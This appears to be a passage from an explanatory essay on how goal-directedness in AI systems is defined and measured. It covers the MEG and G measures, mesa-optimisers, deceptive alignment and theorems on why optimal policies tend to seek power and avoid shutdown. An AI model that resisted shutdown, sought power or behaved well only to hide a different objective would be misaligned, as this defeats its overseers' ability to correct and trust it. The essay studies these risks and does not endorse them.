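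The candy diagram has two decisions. An agent that always waits and then takes the hug scores 1.39, the maximum, for the goal of getting a hug. An agent that always takes the candy scores 0.69 for the goal of getting candy, because only one of its decisions made any difference. An agent that always waits out of habit and then tosses a coin also scores 0.69, for the goal of getting either chocolate or a hug. In a single small environment, the measure can't distinguish this habit from a goal.

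If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can search a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with both known and unknown goals in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In one experiment, they took good policies and replaced some of the moves with random ones. When one tenth of the moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function a small neural network could find. When half were random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at nine tenths both were nearly zero.

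The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that is optimal nine times out of ten, given that fully optimal policies scored between about 17 and 38 in a companion experiment. This is probably because of the kind of mistakes these policies make. A maximum-entropy agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, but a random move is as likely to go over the cliff as to be a harmless detour. MEG is meant to recognise agents at every level of competence, but how well it does so depends on whether their mistakes follow the maximum-entropy pattern.

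The companion experiment tested optimal policies while making the goal wider, from one square to four.

| Squares that count as the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a wide target is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it, so the score for the actual reward mostly falls as the target widens. The score for the narrower goal of reaching only the nearest goal squares stays high, because the policy always heads for those. With four goal squares, the evidence for the narrower goal is almost twice as strong as the evidence for the reward that produced the policy. If someone blocked the nearest squares, an observer who trusted the higher score would have no reason to expect the agent to go to one of the others, but an optimal agent with the wide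 goal would do so.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy's score applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. An earlier causal definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which inspired MEG, relies on such changes. It counts a system as an agent if the system adapts when the consequences of its actions change.

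MEG does better on long-term goals, because the observer can choose a target in the future. One of the paper's theorems shows that if a system can affect a distant target only through some nearer state of the world, its score for the nearer state must be at least as high as its score for the distant one. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, an agent with a goal for next week must show at least as much sign of having a goal for tomorrow. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, since they leave traces in short-term behaviour. But an agent can score high for tomorrow while being completely indifferent to next week, so only a high score for a distant target is evidence of a long-term goal.

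Computing MEG requires the policy or a record of its choices, a way to run other policies in the same environment, and a choice of variables that the goal might concern. A poor choice of variables makes the score meaningless. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal nothing. If the observer leaves out a variable that the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

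### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to propose any particular goal. They ask whether a policy is the sort that someone would get by picking a goal at random and pursuing it well. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- **Uniform policy sampling** picks an action at random for every state.
- **Uniform reward sampling** gives every state or transition a random reward and then finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards.
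- **Uniform sparsity sampling** does the same but puts real rewards in only a few places. An agent may have to cross many unrewarded states to reach one, so these policies should be more far-sighted. Sparse reward functions are also simple, which keeps out contrived goals that need a reward for every state.

The measure G is a ratio. It divides the probability of getting the policy from one of the goal-based methods by the probability of getting it from a less goal-directed method. For example:

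G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

In the candy diagram, a policy has to specify a choice at the start and a choice at the waiting state, even if the agent never gets there, so there are four policies. Choosing actions at random produces each of them a quarter of the time. Suppose a far-sighted agent gets independent random rewards for the candy, the chocolate and the hug. Each is the best outcome a third of the time, so "wait, then chocolate" and "wait, then hug" are each optimal with probability 1/3. The two policies that take the candy differ only in what they would have chosen after waiting, so the remaining 1/3 is split equally between them, giving 1/6 each.

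| Policy | Random actions | Random rewards | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then chocolate | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Wait, then hug | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Candy (would have chosen chocolate) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Candy (would have chosen the hug) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Someone who loves candy and takes it gets half the score of someone who waits, although both pursue their goals perfectly. The measure gives higher scores to policies that suit many goals, as keeping options open does, so a connection with power-seeking is built into it. If policies with a high G turn out to seek power, that isn't independent evidence that goal-directed systems do.

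In larger environments nobody can list all the policies, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by two of the methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then by Bayes' rule G = p / (1 − p). In the candy diagram, a perfect classifier would give the waiting policies a probability of 4/7, so G would again be 4/3.

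Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, one of which was to stay put. The most useful feature for telling goal-based policies from random ones was whether the policy stayed put, followed by the number of exits from the states it visited. Policies that stayed put less and visited states with more exits were more likely to have come from a goal. Xu and Rivera note that these features match what Turner and colleagues found about optimal policies and power.

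The method didn't work well in environments with less structure, where 10,000 random reward functions led to almost as many different optimal policies, so the optimal policies were hard to tell from random ones. The classifiers also failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards, the comparison most relevant to far-sightedness.

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a program drives a taxi to deliver a passenger. Here the classifiers did learn to tell sparse from ordinary rewards. To find out what the classifiers had learned, Xu and Rivera damaged some trained policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera then swapped the actions in every state in pairs, but kept the taxi still wherever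 it had stayed still before, and the ratings again stayed the same. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stays put. In another test, they made policies move in about half of the states where they had previously stayed put, and were surprised that the ratings went up.

These failures are evidence against the trained classifiers more than against the ratio G. But outside tiny examples, the classifiers are the only practical way to estimate G, and Xu and Rivera had no independent standard of goal-directedness to check them against. They also tried the approach on a language model, and describe all their results as preliminary.

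To use the method, an observer needs the whole policy, not just a record of some of its actions, and an environment in which to train many other policies for comparison. Because the whole policy covers states that the system seldom reaches, a high score reflects behaviour in some unfamiliar situations, but only within that environment. Xu and Rivera also offer what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies will score low. If a policy is optimal only because of one large immediate reward, many other policies that make the same choice are also optimal, and each gets a small share of the probability. This is a reason to expect a link between high scores and far-sightedness, but the experiments did little to confirm it.

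### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases are less damaging to MEG than they first seem. In one, the cheese is gone, and a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall in whichever way it goes. MEG scores both cases zero if the utility function counts only whether the mouse gets the cheese or ends up in the hole. If it also counts how quickly the mouse falls in, the mouse can influence the result and may get a positive score. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese, since MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that it is absent.

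Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still want the cheese if it has to wait to eat it. All of these goals predict the same run. The wide target in CliffWorld shows the problem, because the best-scoring goal there was not the one that had shaped the policy. More experiments can rule out some candidate goals, but only those the observer has thought of.

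Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move now depends on how the other makes its decisions, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI system seeking power would deal with people and other machines, so a measure designed for a single agent in a passive environment has a serious gap.

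They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Some researchers working on these formal approaches would agree. *Agents and Devices* is subtitled "a relative definition of agency", and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional, with many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws on Dennett to conclude, more confidently, that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is at least good evidence that it really is one.

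This disagreement matters less than it may seem for predicting whether a machine will seek power, because a useful description is enough if it stays useful when the machine gets new opportunities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which observers could in principle identify a system's goal from its behaviour. The observers must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments to test the system in, and the system must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to every new environment. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Assuming the last condition also takes for granted what someone worried about power-seeking would want to find out, which is whether the system's goal carries over to new environments.

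## Goal-directedness defined by what happens inside the system

The other way to define goal-directedness is by how a system chooses its actions. On this view, a system is goal-directed if it represents a goal, works out what various plans would lead to, and chooses a plan because of its expected effect on that goal. For example, a person does this when they hear a forecast of rain, imagine getting soaked and take an umbrella. A young sunflower turning towards the sun isn't goal-directed in this sense, even though assuming that it wants light predicts its movements quite well.

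This sort of definition could better help us predict how a system will behave in new situations. If we know that a machine compares plans by how much coffee they deliver, we can ask which plan would rank highest by that measure when someone reaches for the off switch.

### Six abilities

Ngo thought that the intentional stance works only when we already know roughly what goals a system is likely to have. We know this about people and chess programs, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. He also wanted to allow for systems that pursue a goal without choosing the best means, and he thought we would have to examine their reasoning to find out their goals. He proposed six abilities that contribute to goal-directedness, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

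| Ability | What a system with it does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A model that learned from abstract data and has no place for itself in its picture of the world |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that can only split a question into parts and solve them in order |
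| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who follows a moral rule whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Puts all its effort into the plan it judges best | A person torn between a diet and a cake |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans when circumstances change | An agent that makes one plan and sticks to it regardless |

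A calculator has none of these abilities. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo offered the list as a starting point and did not claim it was precise or complete.

The argument for power-seeking depends on some of these abilities more than others. Planning and consequentialism are essential if power is a means to something else. In the candy diagram, waiting is worthwhile only because of what comes after it, so an agent has a reason to wait only if it looks two steps ahead and cares about what happens then. For scale, time matters most, because the goal has to extend past the point where the power becomes useful. That point may not be very distant. Ngo noted that humans took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, as many people each invented a slightly better tool or explored a little further.

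Self-awareness matters for shutdown because a system can't work out that its own shutdown would interfere with its goal unless its model of the world includes itself. This requirement doesn't appear in the power-seeking theorems because their diagrams already include shutdown as a state that the agent can avoid. Coherence and flexibility affect how well a system seeks power more than whether it has a reason to. Someone undecided about her career, for example, may still save money. But an inflexible system would probably miss an opportunity unlike anything in its training, and people could stop it fairly easily.

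Even a system with all six wouldn't necessarily seek power. Ngo pointed out that its goal could be to remain subordinate to humans. A system with few of them could still want power for its own sake, or could gain power without aiming for it because people hand it over.

### Search inside a network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a stricter definition. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Most neural networks that classify images are like the bottle cap. Training searches for weights that produce few errors, but the finished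 network need not search.

Some trained networks might themselves run a search. A network that solves a maze could store a list of turns, or it could contain a general procedure for comparing paths. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective its search uses a mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the network's behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from what it does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave as it does, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search.

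Knowing that a system uses search helps predict what it will do in new situations, because search can work there too. A procedure for comparing paths can find a way through a new maze, but a list of turns for one maze is useless in another.

The definition may be both too narrow and too broad. Ngo asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If it represents little, people may not count as optimisers, although they plainly pursue goals and power. The definition also seems to include gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which reduces errors through repeated small changes. Gradient descent is a search with an objective, but it involves no planning. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they themselves noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

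### Clean and messy goals

The definition fits best if a system's goal is separate from the rest of its thinking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness. He imagines a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains the system's knowledge and reasoning ability. If someone put a different goal in the slot, the same engine would pursue it. In a system with "messy" goal-directedness, behaviour that looks purposeful comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different circumstances trigger, and the goals are hard to separate from the abilities.

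People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, as if they had a general-purpose engine, but they also walk past a cookie jar and eat a cookie without having decided to. Carlsmith describes two men of equal ability who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the money to donate to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob has a good reason to work hard, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him gentler and distracts him. If Bob's goal-directedness were clean, his compassion would influence his choice of job without affecting how he did it.

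Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphexish", a word that comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. In a much-repeated story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow and goes in to inspect it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and will do this over and over. Her behaviour serves a purpose until the situation changes slightly. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain sphexish to some extent, because rules of thumb are fast and work well in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts could fail in another market.

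Messy systems can still seek power, as human history shows. But it is harder to infer from a messy system's goal that it will take the actions that would best serve that goal. A clean planner that wants to finish its work has the same reason to avoid shutdown in every situation where shutdown would prevent it from finishing. A messy system might resist shutdown in the middle of a task and accept it in a conversation, because the two situations trigger different habits. Carlsmith considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways that the whole discussion of AI alignment could be seriously mistaken.

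### A table that copies a planner

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by Shah, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One calculates the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, so any measure based on their moves gives them the same score. Only the first is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

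Shah then reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The program that calculates still plays perfectly, while the table still produces lines of three. For Shah, the point of saying that a system has a goal is to predict what it will do in new circumstances.

The example gives internal definitions limited support, because the two programs behave differently only in a situation that nobody had tried. Extending the table to cover the reversed rules would remove that difference. A table that copied a planner in every possible situation would avoid shutdown whenever the planner did, so its lack of a search would not help anyone trying to turn it off.

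In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block used a similar case to argue that behaviour does not settle whether something is intelligent. He claimed that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible situations, yet only one would be intelligent, because of how each processes information. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that if Block's machine lacks intelligence, the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Predicting power-seeking does not depend on who is right, because the two systems Block describes would do the same things.

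In practice, nobody could build most of these tables. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions that can occur in play, but chess has more than 10⁴⁰. A finite system that copes with a huge variety of situations must use a shortcut, and planning is an obvious one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, if the goals are complicated enough and the environment diverse enough, an agent that behaves as if it has a goal will also have an explicit goal and an explicit process that optimises for it. It leaves open whether a large enough collection of rules of thumb could perform equally well.

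Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result in *General agents contain world models* that is relevant to part of this. Their agents receive goals made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence. An agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

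An observer can learn how the environment works just by studying such an agent's policy. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and note which one it goes for, since this reveals which it is more likely to achieve. With enough of these choices, the observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

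√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 for goals with 10 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 100. In contrast, the policy of an agent that only has to achieve something on its next step may contain no information about these probabilities. Competence over long sequences of sub-goals therefore requires a policy that encodes a lot of information about the world.

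But this is only a model of the world, not a goal or a search. The theorem applies to any competent policy, however the agent implements it, so it would also apply to a large enough lookup table. Richens and colleagues say their result does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. They also assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent outcomes such as shutdown or the candy.

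### Weak planners and hidden aims

Internal definitions work better than behavioural ones for a planner that is too weak to reach its goal. The short-sighted agent that takes the candy although it wants a hug does represent a goal and compare its options. But it behaves as if it wants candy, and the measure developed by MacDermott and colleagues gives it the same score for that goal as an agent that really does want candy. If an engineer let it look two steps ahead, it would start waiting for the hug, which would surprise anyone who had relied on the score.

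The opposite mistake is to trust a system that behaves well for the wrong reason. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for the case where a network has learned what its training rewards and behaves accordingly, but only because this serves a different objective. While the deception lasts, the network may behave exactly as a trustworthy one would. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives inability and deception as reasons to look inside a system as well as at its behaviour.

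A behavioural definition could still classify the deceptive network correctly if it covered everything the network would ever do. In the discussion of *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi answered a similar objection by saying that a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That is true, but the system may not do so until people have put it to use and given it more power.

Carlsmith suggests that deception of this kind may require a relatively clean goal. Good habits could be enough to make a model helpful, but a deceptive model has to behave well because it has calculated that doing so serves its goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. If he is right, the systems whose behaviour is most misleading may also have goals that are easier to find by looking inside them, at least with good enough tools.

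### Whether anyone can detect a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard reject both approaches. They argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem that the same behaviour fits many goals. Two systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability, so there may be no internal pattern that all systems that seek cheese share. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. A mouse might be searching for cheese but be aware only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut might set off for the Evening Star without realising that it is Venus.

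Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained a classifier to tell, from a network's weights alone, which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and a more flexible one also failed. They concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledged that the classifiers might be at fault.

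This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The networks only sorted points, so they had no plans and no goals in Ngo's or Hubinger's sense. Their weights determine how they sort points, so the weights must contain information about the task. Someone could probably have identified the task by running each network on a few examples. The experiment does show that this information can be hard to read from the weights.

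Their evidence from biology is a bigger problem for internal definitions. They cite a study of mice whose brains seemed to track their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. Such an animal could competently pursue several different outcomes, yet a researcher looking for a stored objective might find none.

Their critics can accept much of this and still make predictions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, agree that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame. This frame includes where the observer draws the system's boundary (a person holding a stick may be one system or two) and what the observer counts as a meaningful goal. But they suggest that observers could choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains what happens.

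*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. Perhaps it does, but a description that depends on a perspective can still give correct predictions. If a passenger throws a ball along a moving train, someone on the platform and someone in the carriage will measure different speeds but agree about whether the ball hits the far wall. Similarly, two engineers could disagree about whether a machine "wants" to stay on and still make the same prediction about whether it will block its off switch. They can check that prediction against the machine's behaviour.

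Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings, but they would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. Simulations also don't show what a system will do in situations nobody simulated, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people may use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

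### What evaluators can check before deployment

Behavioural definitions are much easier to apply, because anyone who can run a system can record its choices and score them. But it is difficult to conclude from those choices how the system will behave in other situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how difficult. They begin by assuming, generously, that the observer knows the system's goal, that the system always chooses what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its choices are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

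Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original patients, treatment A works for 40% and treatment B for 60%, and the AI knows this. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs fit all the existing data, but they disagree about the new patients:

| What the AI might believe | Success of A in new patients | Success of B in new patients | Its choice |
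|---|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% | A |

Even if the observer knows the AI's goal exactly, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice once the AI learns that conditions have changed in some unspecified way. The same is true if the observer has no idea how the AI's real goal relates to the one its behaviour suggests. Partial knowledge of the change or of this relationship helps the observer predict what the AI will do.

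These limits rule out certainty, but an observer may still have good reason to favour one prediction over another, because beliefs can fit the data and still be far-fetched. However, a gap between real and apparent goals makes the behavioural evidence uninformative, and that gap is what someone who suspects deception is worried about.

Internal definitions allow better predictions but are harder to apply. If evaluators knew a system's goal and beliefs, and knew that it chose plans by comparing their outcomes, they could work out what it would probably do in situations it had never faced. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser, because researchers could see little of networks' inner workings and had no precise general definition of an optimiser. A messy system might also have no single objective.

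*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. In similar work on what networks represent about the world, researchers alter a suspected representation and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. If changing a suspected goal from tea to coffee made a robot plan new routes to the coffee machine, that would be much better evidence of a stored goal than finding a pattern that merely accompanies trips to the kettle.

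Shimi's later position combines the two approaches. He thinks goal-directedness should be defined by behaviour, because what matters about goal-directed systems is the range of things they might do, but that knowing a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. This seems right for power-seeking. If evaluators found that a system compares long plans by their outcomes and that its model of the world includes its own shutdown, they would have a reason to expect it to resist being shut down in some circumstances, even if it had accepted shutdown in every test so far.

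## Why optimal policies tend to seek power

A system that compares plans by their outcomes has a reason to resist shutdown only if staying on leads to better outcomes by its own measure. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that it usually would. Proving this requires describing an environment precisely and counting the goals for which staying on leads to better outcomes.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an early attempt at a formal account first released in November 2015, models a universe made up of separate regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available. Its utility is the sum of one term per region, which depends on that region's final state. If a region's term never varies, the agent is indifferent to that region. It might be indifferent to the region where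 people live, and some writers had suggested that such an agent would leave people alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that an agent probably wouldn't leave the human region in their model alone. In the model, extra resources can only add to the actions available to the agent, so they never do harm. For example, the agent might use spare materials to build solar panels in the human region and eventually get back everything it had used. They call this kind of plan a "cheap lunch" and prove that if the agent's current plan gains nothing from the region, adding a cheap lunch won't make the result worse. If the extra energy also makes a better plan possible somewhere else, leaving the region alone is no longer optimal. The model also implies that the agent will trade with others only as long as it gains more from trading than from taking what they have.

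These conclusions follow quickly from the assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted that their theorems would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The conclusions depend largely on the assumption that the world contains resources and that having more of them is never a burden. Turner and colleagues dropped this assumption and worked out what they could prove from the layout of states in a bare Markov decision process.

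### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many different goals. They write this measure as POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, meaning the expected return of the best policy for the reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, so that POWER stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

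To take an average, we need to know how likely each reward function is. The simplest assumption is that each state has an independent random reward, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent that can never leave its state gets that state's reward forever, so its POWER is ½. An agent that can choose which of n states to stay in does better, because the highest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average.

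In the candy diagram, a far-sighted agent cares almost entirely about which of the three final outcomes it ends up with:

| Where the agent is | Outcomes still open | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3/4 |
| After waiting | 2 | 2/3 |
| After taking the candy | 1 | 1/2 |

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a next state with more POWER. Waiting therefore seeks POWER compared with taking the candy, although the agent has less POWER after waiting than it had at the start. An agent can also seek power at one step and give it up at the next, as this one does when it waits and then chooses the hug.

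The ranking of actions by how much power they give can depend on the discount rate. Suppose one flatmate chooses tonight's restaurant and the other chooses where they both live next year. The first has more power if only the near future counts, and the second has more if the distant future does.

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal, which sometimes gives odd results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant based on the policy the agent would actually come up with. In their example, turning left leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Turning right leads to three, but two of them are each reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the layout and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2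 under this variant. This rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and would reach 5/6 if it could find all five. Turning right gives more POWER under the original definition, but an ordinary agent keeps more usable options by turning left.

### When more power is not the better choice

The definition of POWER doesn't settle which action is optimal. For that, we have to count reward functions. A far-sighted agent in the candy diagram should wait for two thirds of them, because two of the three outcomes lie beyond the waiting state. For other discount rates, waiting is better when

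R(candy) < (1 − γ) R(wait) + γ × max(R(chocolate), R(hug))

The reward for candy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is below some number in that range is the number itself. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of the right-hand side:

(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

As the agent becomes more far-sighted, this rises from one half to two thirds. In this example, the action that seeks more POWER is also optimal for more goals, but the two can come apart. The sixth version of Turner and colleagues' paper gives this counterexample:

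```
start --> glade  (for good)
start --> oasis --> rock --> mountains  (for good)
                         \--> house      (for good)
```

The oasis has more POWER than the glade, because an agent that goes there still has a choice to make. But if the chance of a state's reward being below x is x², so that high rewards are more common than low ones, the glade is the better choice for more than half of the reward functions when the agent is short-sighted enough. The glade gives one reward forever, while the return from the oasis route is a weighted average of several rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward.

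Turner and colleagues report that about 91% of reward functions favour the glade at a discount rate of 0.12. This figure seems wrong. The glade is optimal if its reward is higher than the other route's weighted average, y, which has probability 1 − y² with these rewards. Averaging over the possible values of y gives about 51%. The share can't exceed 5/9 at any discount rate, because the average of y is at least 2/3 and so the average of y² is at least 4/9. The counterexample still works, since 51% is a majority. With uniform rewards the share would be 1/2 − γ²/6, which is always a minority, so whether most reward functions favour the glade can depend on the distribution of rewards as well as on the diagram.

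Far-sightedness does not fully remove the problem. In the counterexample with a detour, which appears in both the paper and Turner's thesis, the two routes have POWER of 3/4 and 2/3, but the route with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of goals. POWER measures how well goals can be achieved on average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many. Counting the goals for which a route is optimal ignores the size of those gains and losses.

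### What "most goals" means

The first six versions of the paper assume that each state's reward is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution. Real goals don't fit this assumption. For example, a person who wants a tidy house values thousands of similar states for the same reason. The seventh version, released in June 2021, drops this assumption from the theorems, and Turner and colleagues published them in that form at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year.

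The new version starts from any reward function and swaps its values among the states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions is the **orbit** of the original. For example, suppose an agent values candy at 3, chocolate at 2 and a hug at 1. Swapping these values among the three outcomes gives six goals:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move if far-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
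| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

The full orbit also moves values to and from the start and waiting states. If all five states have different values, this gives 120 goals, 80 of which favour waiting, so the proportion is the same.

Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, the first action is better for at least as many goals as the second. Goals for which the two actions are equally good don't count towards either side. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because equal numbers are enough. However, they also prove that the reverse statement is false, which means that in at least one orbit the first action is better for strictly more goals. The definition is also demanding, because it has to hold whatever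 goal we start from. Even among the variants of a very harmless goal, those that favour the second action can't outnumber those that favour the first.

The definition also applies when we are unsure of an agent's goal, because we can swap the states in a probability distribution over reward functions rather than in a single reward function. If the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, swapping states leaves the distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has one member, and the new theorems give the old result as a special case.

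### The counting argument

The proof for the candy diagram is short:

1. Take any goal for which candy is strictly the best outcome.
2. Swap the values of candy and chocolate. Chocolate is now strictly best, so a far-sighted agent should wait.
3. Swapping the values back recovers the original goal, so two different candy goals never turn into the same chocolate goal.
4. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many goals that favour waiting as goals that favour candy.

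Swapping candy with the hug instead produces a second set of goals that favour waiting. The two sets don't overlap, because each has a different best outcome. So each goal that favours candy has at least two counterparts that favour waiting, which is where the two thirds comes from. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a swap that turns chocolate goals into candy goals leaves the hug goals favouring waiting.

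In the paper, Turner and colleagues asked whether more of these swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency, and Turner later proved that they do. If one action leads to n separate copies of what the other leads to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in every orbit favour the first action or are indifferent. With a hundred final outcomes beyond the waiting state, at most one goal in 101 could make candy strictly best.

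Chess programs show the same effect. Even a program that assigns random values to positions plays better when it searches further ahead. A branch with many positions is more likely to contain a very high value, so the program tends to choose moves that leave its pieces free to move, and mobility is useful in real chess.

### The theorems

The published theorems extend this argument from three outcomes to larger environments. They require the possibilities in one branch to contain a *copy* of those in another, meaning that swapping the names of some states turns everything the agent could do in the second branch into something it could do in the first.

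The first theorem concerns **keeping options open**. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left. Then going right tends to be optimal, in the sense of "most" above, if the agent can reach the two branches only by choosing between them at this fork. Going right also tends to seek more POWER if an agent that goes left can't come back. This holds for every discount rate, but few environments have branches that match so exactly. Even the candy diagram doesn't, because the agent can have candy from the next step onwards but has to wait an extra step for chocolate, and renaming the states doesn't remove that delay.

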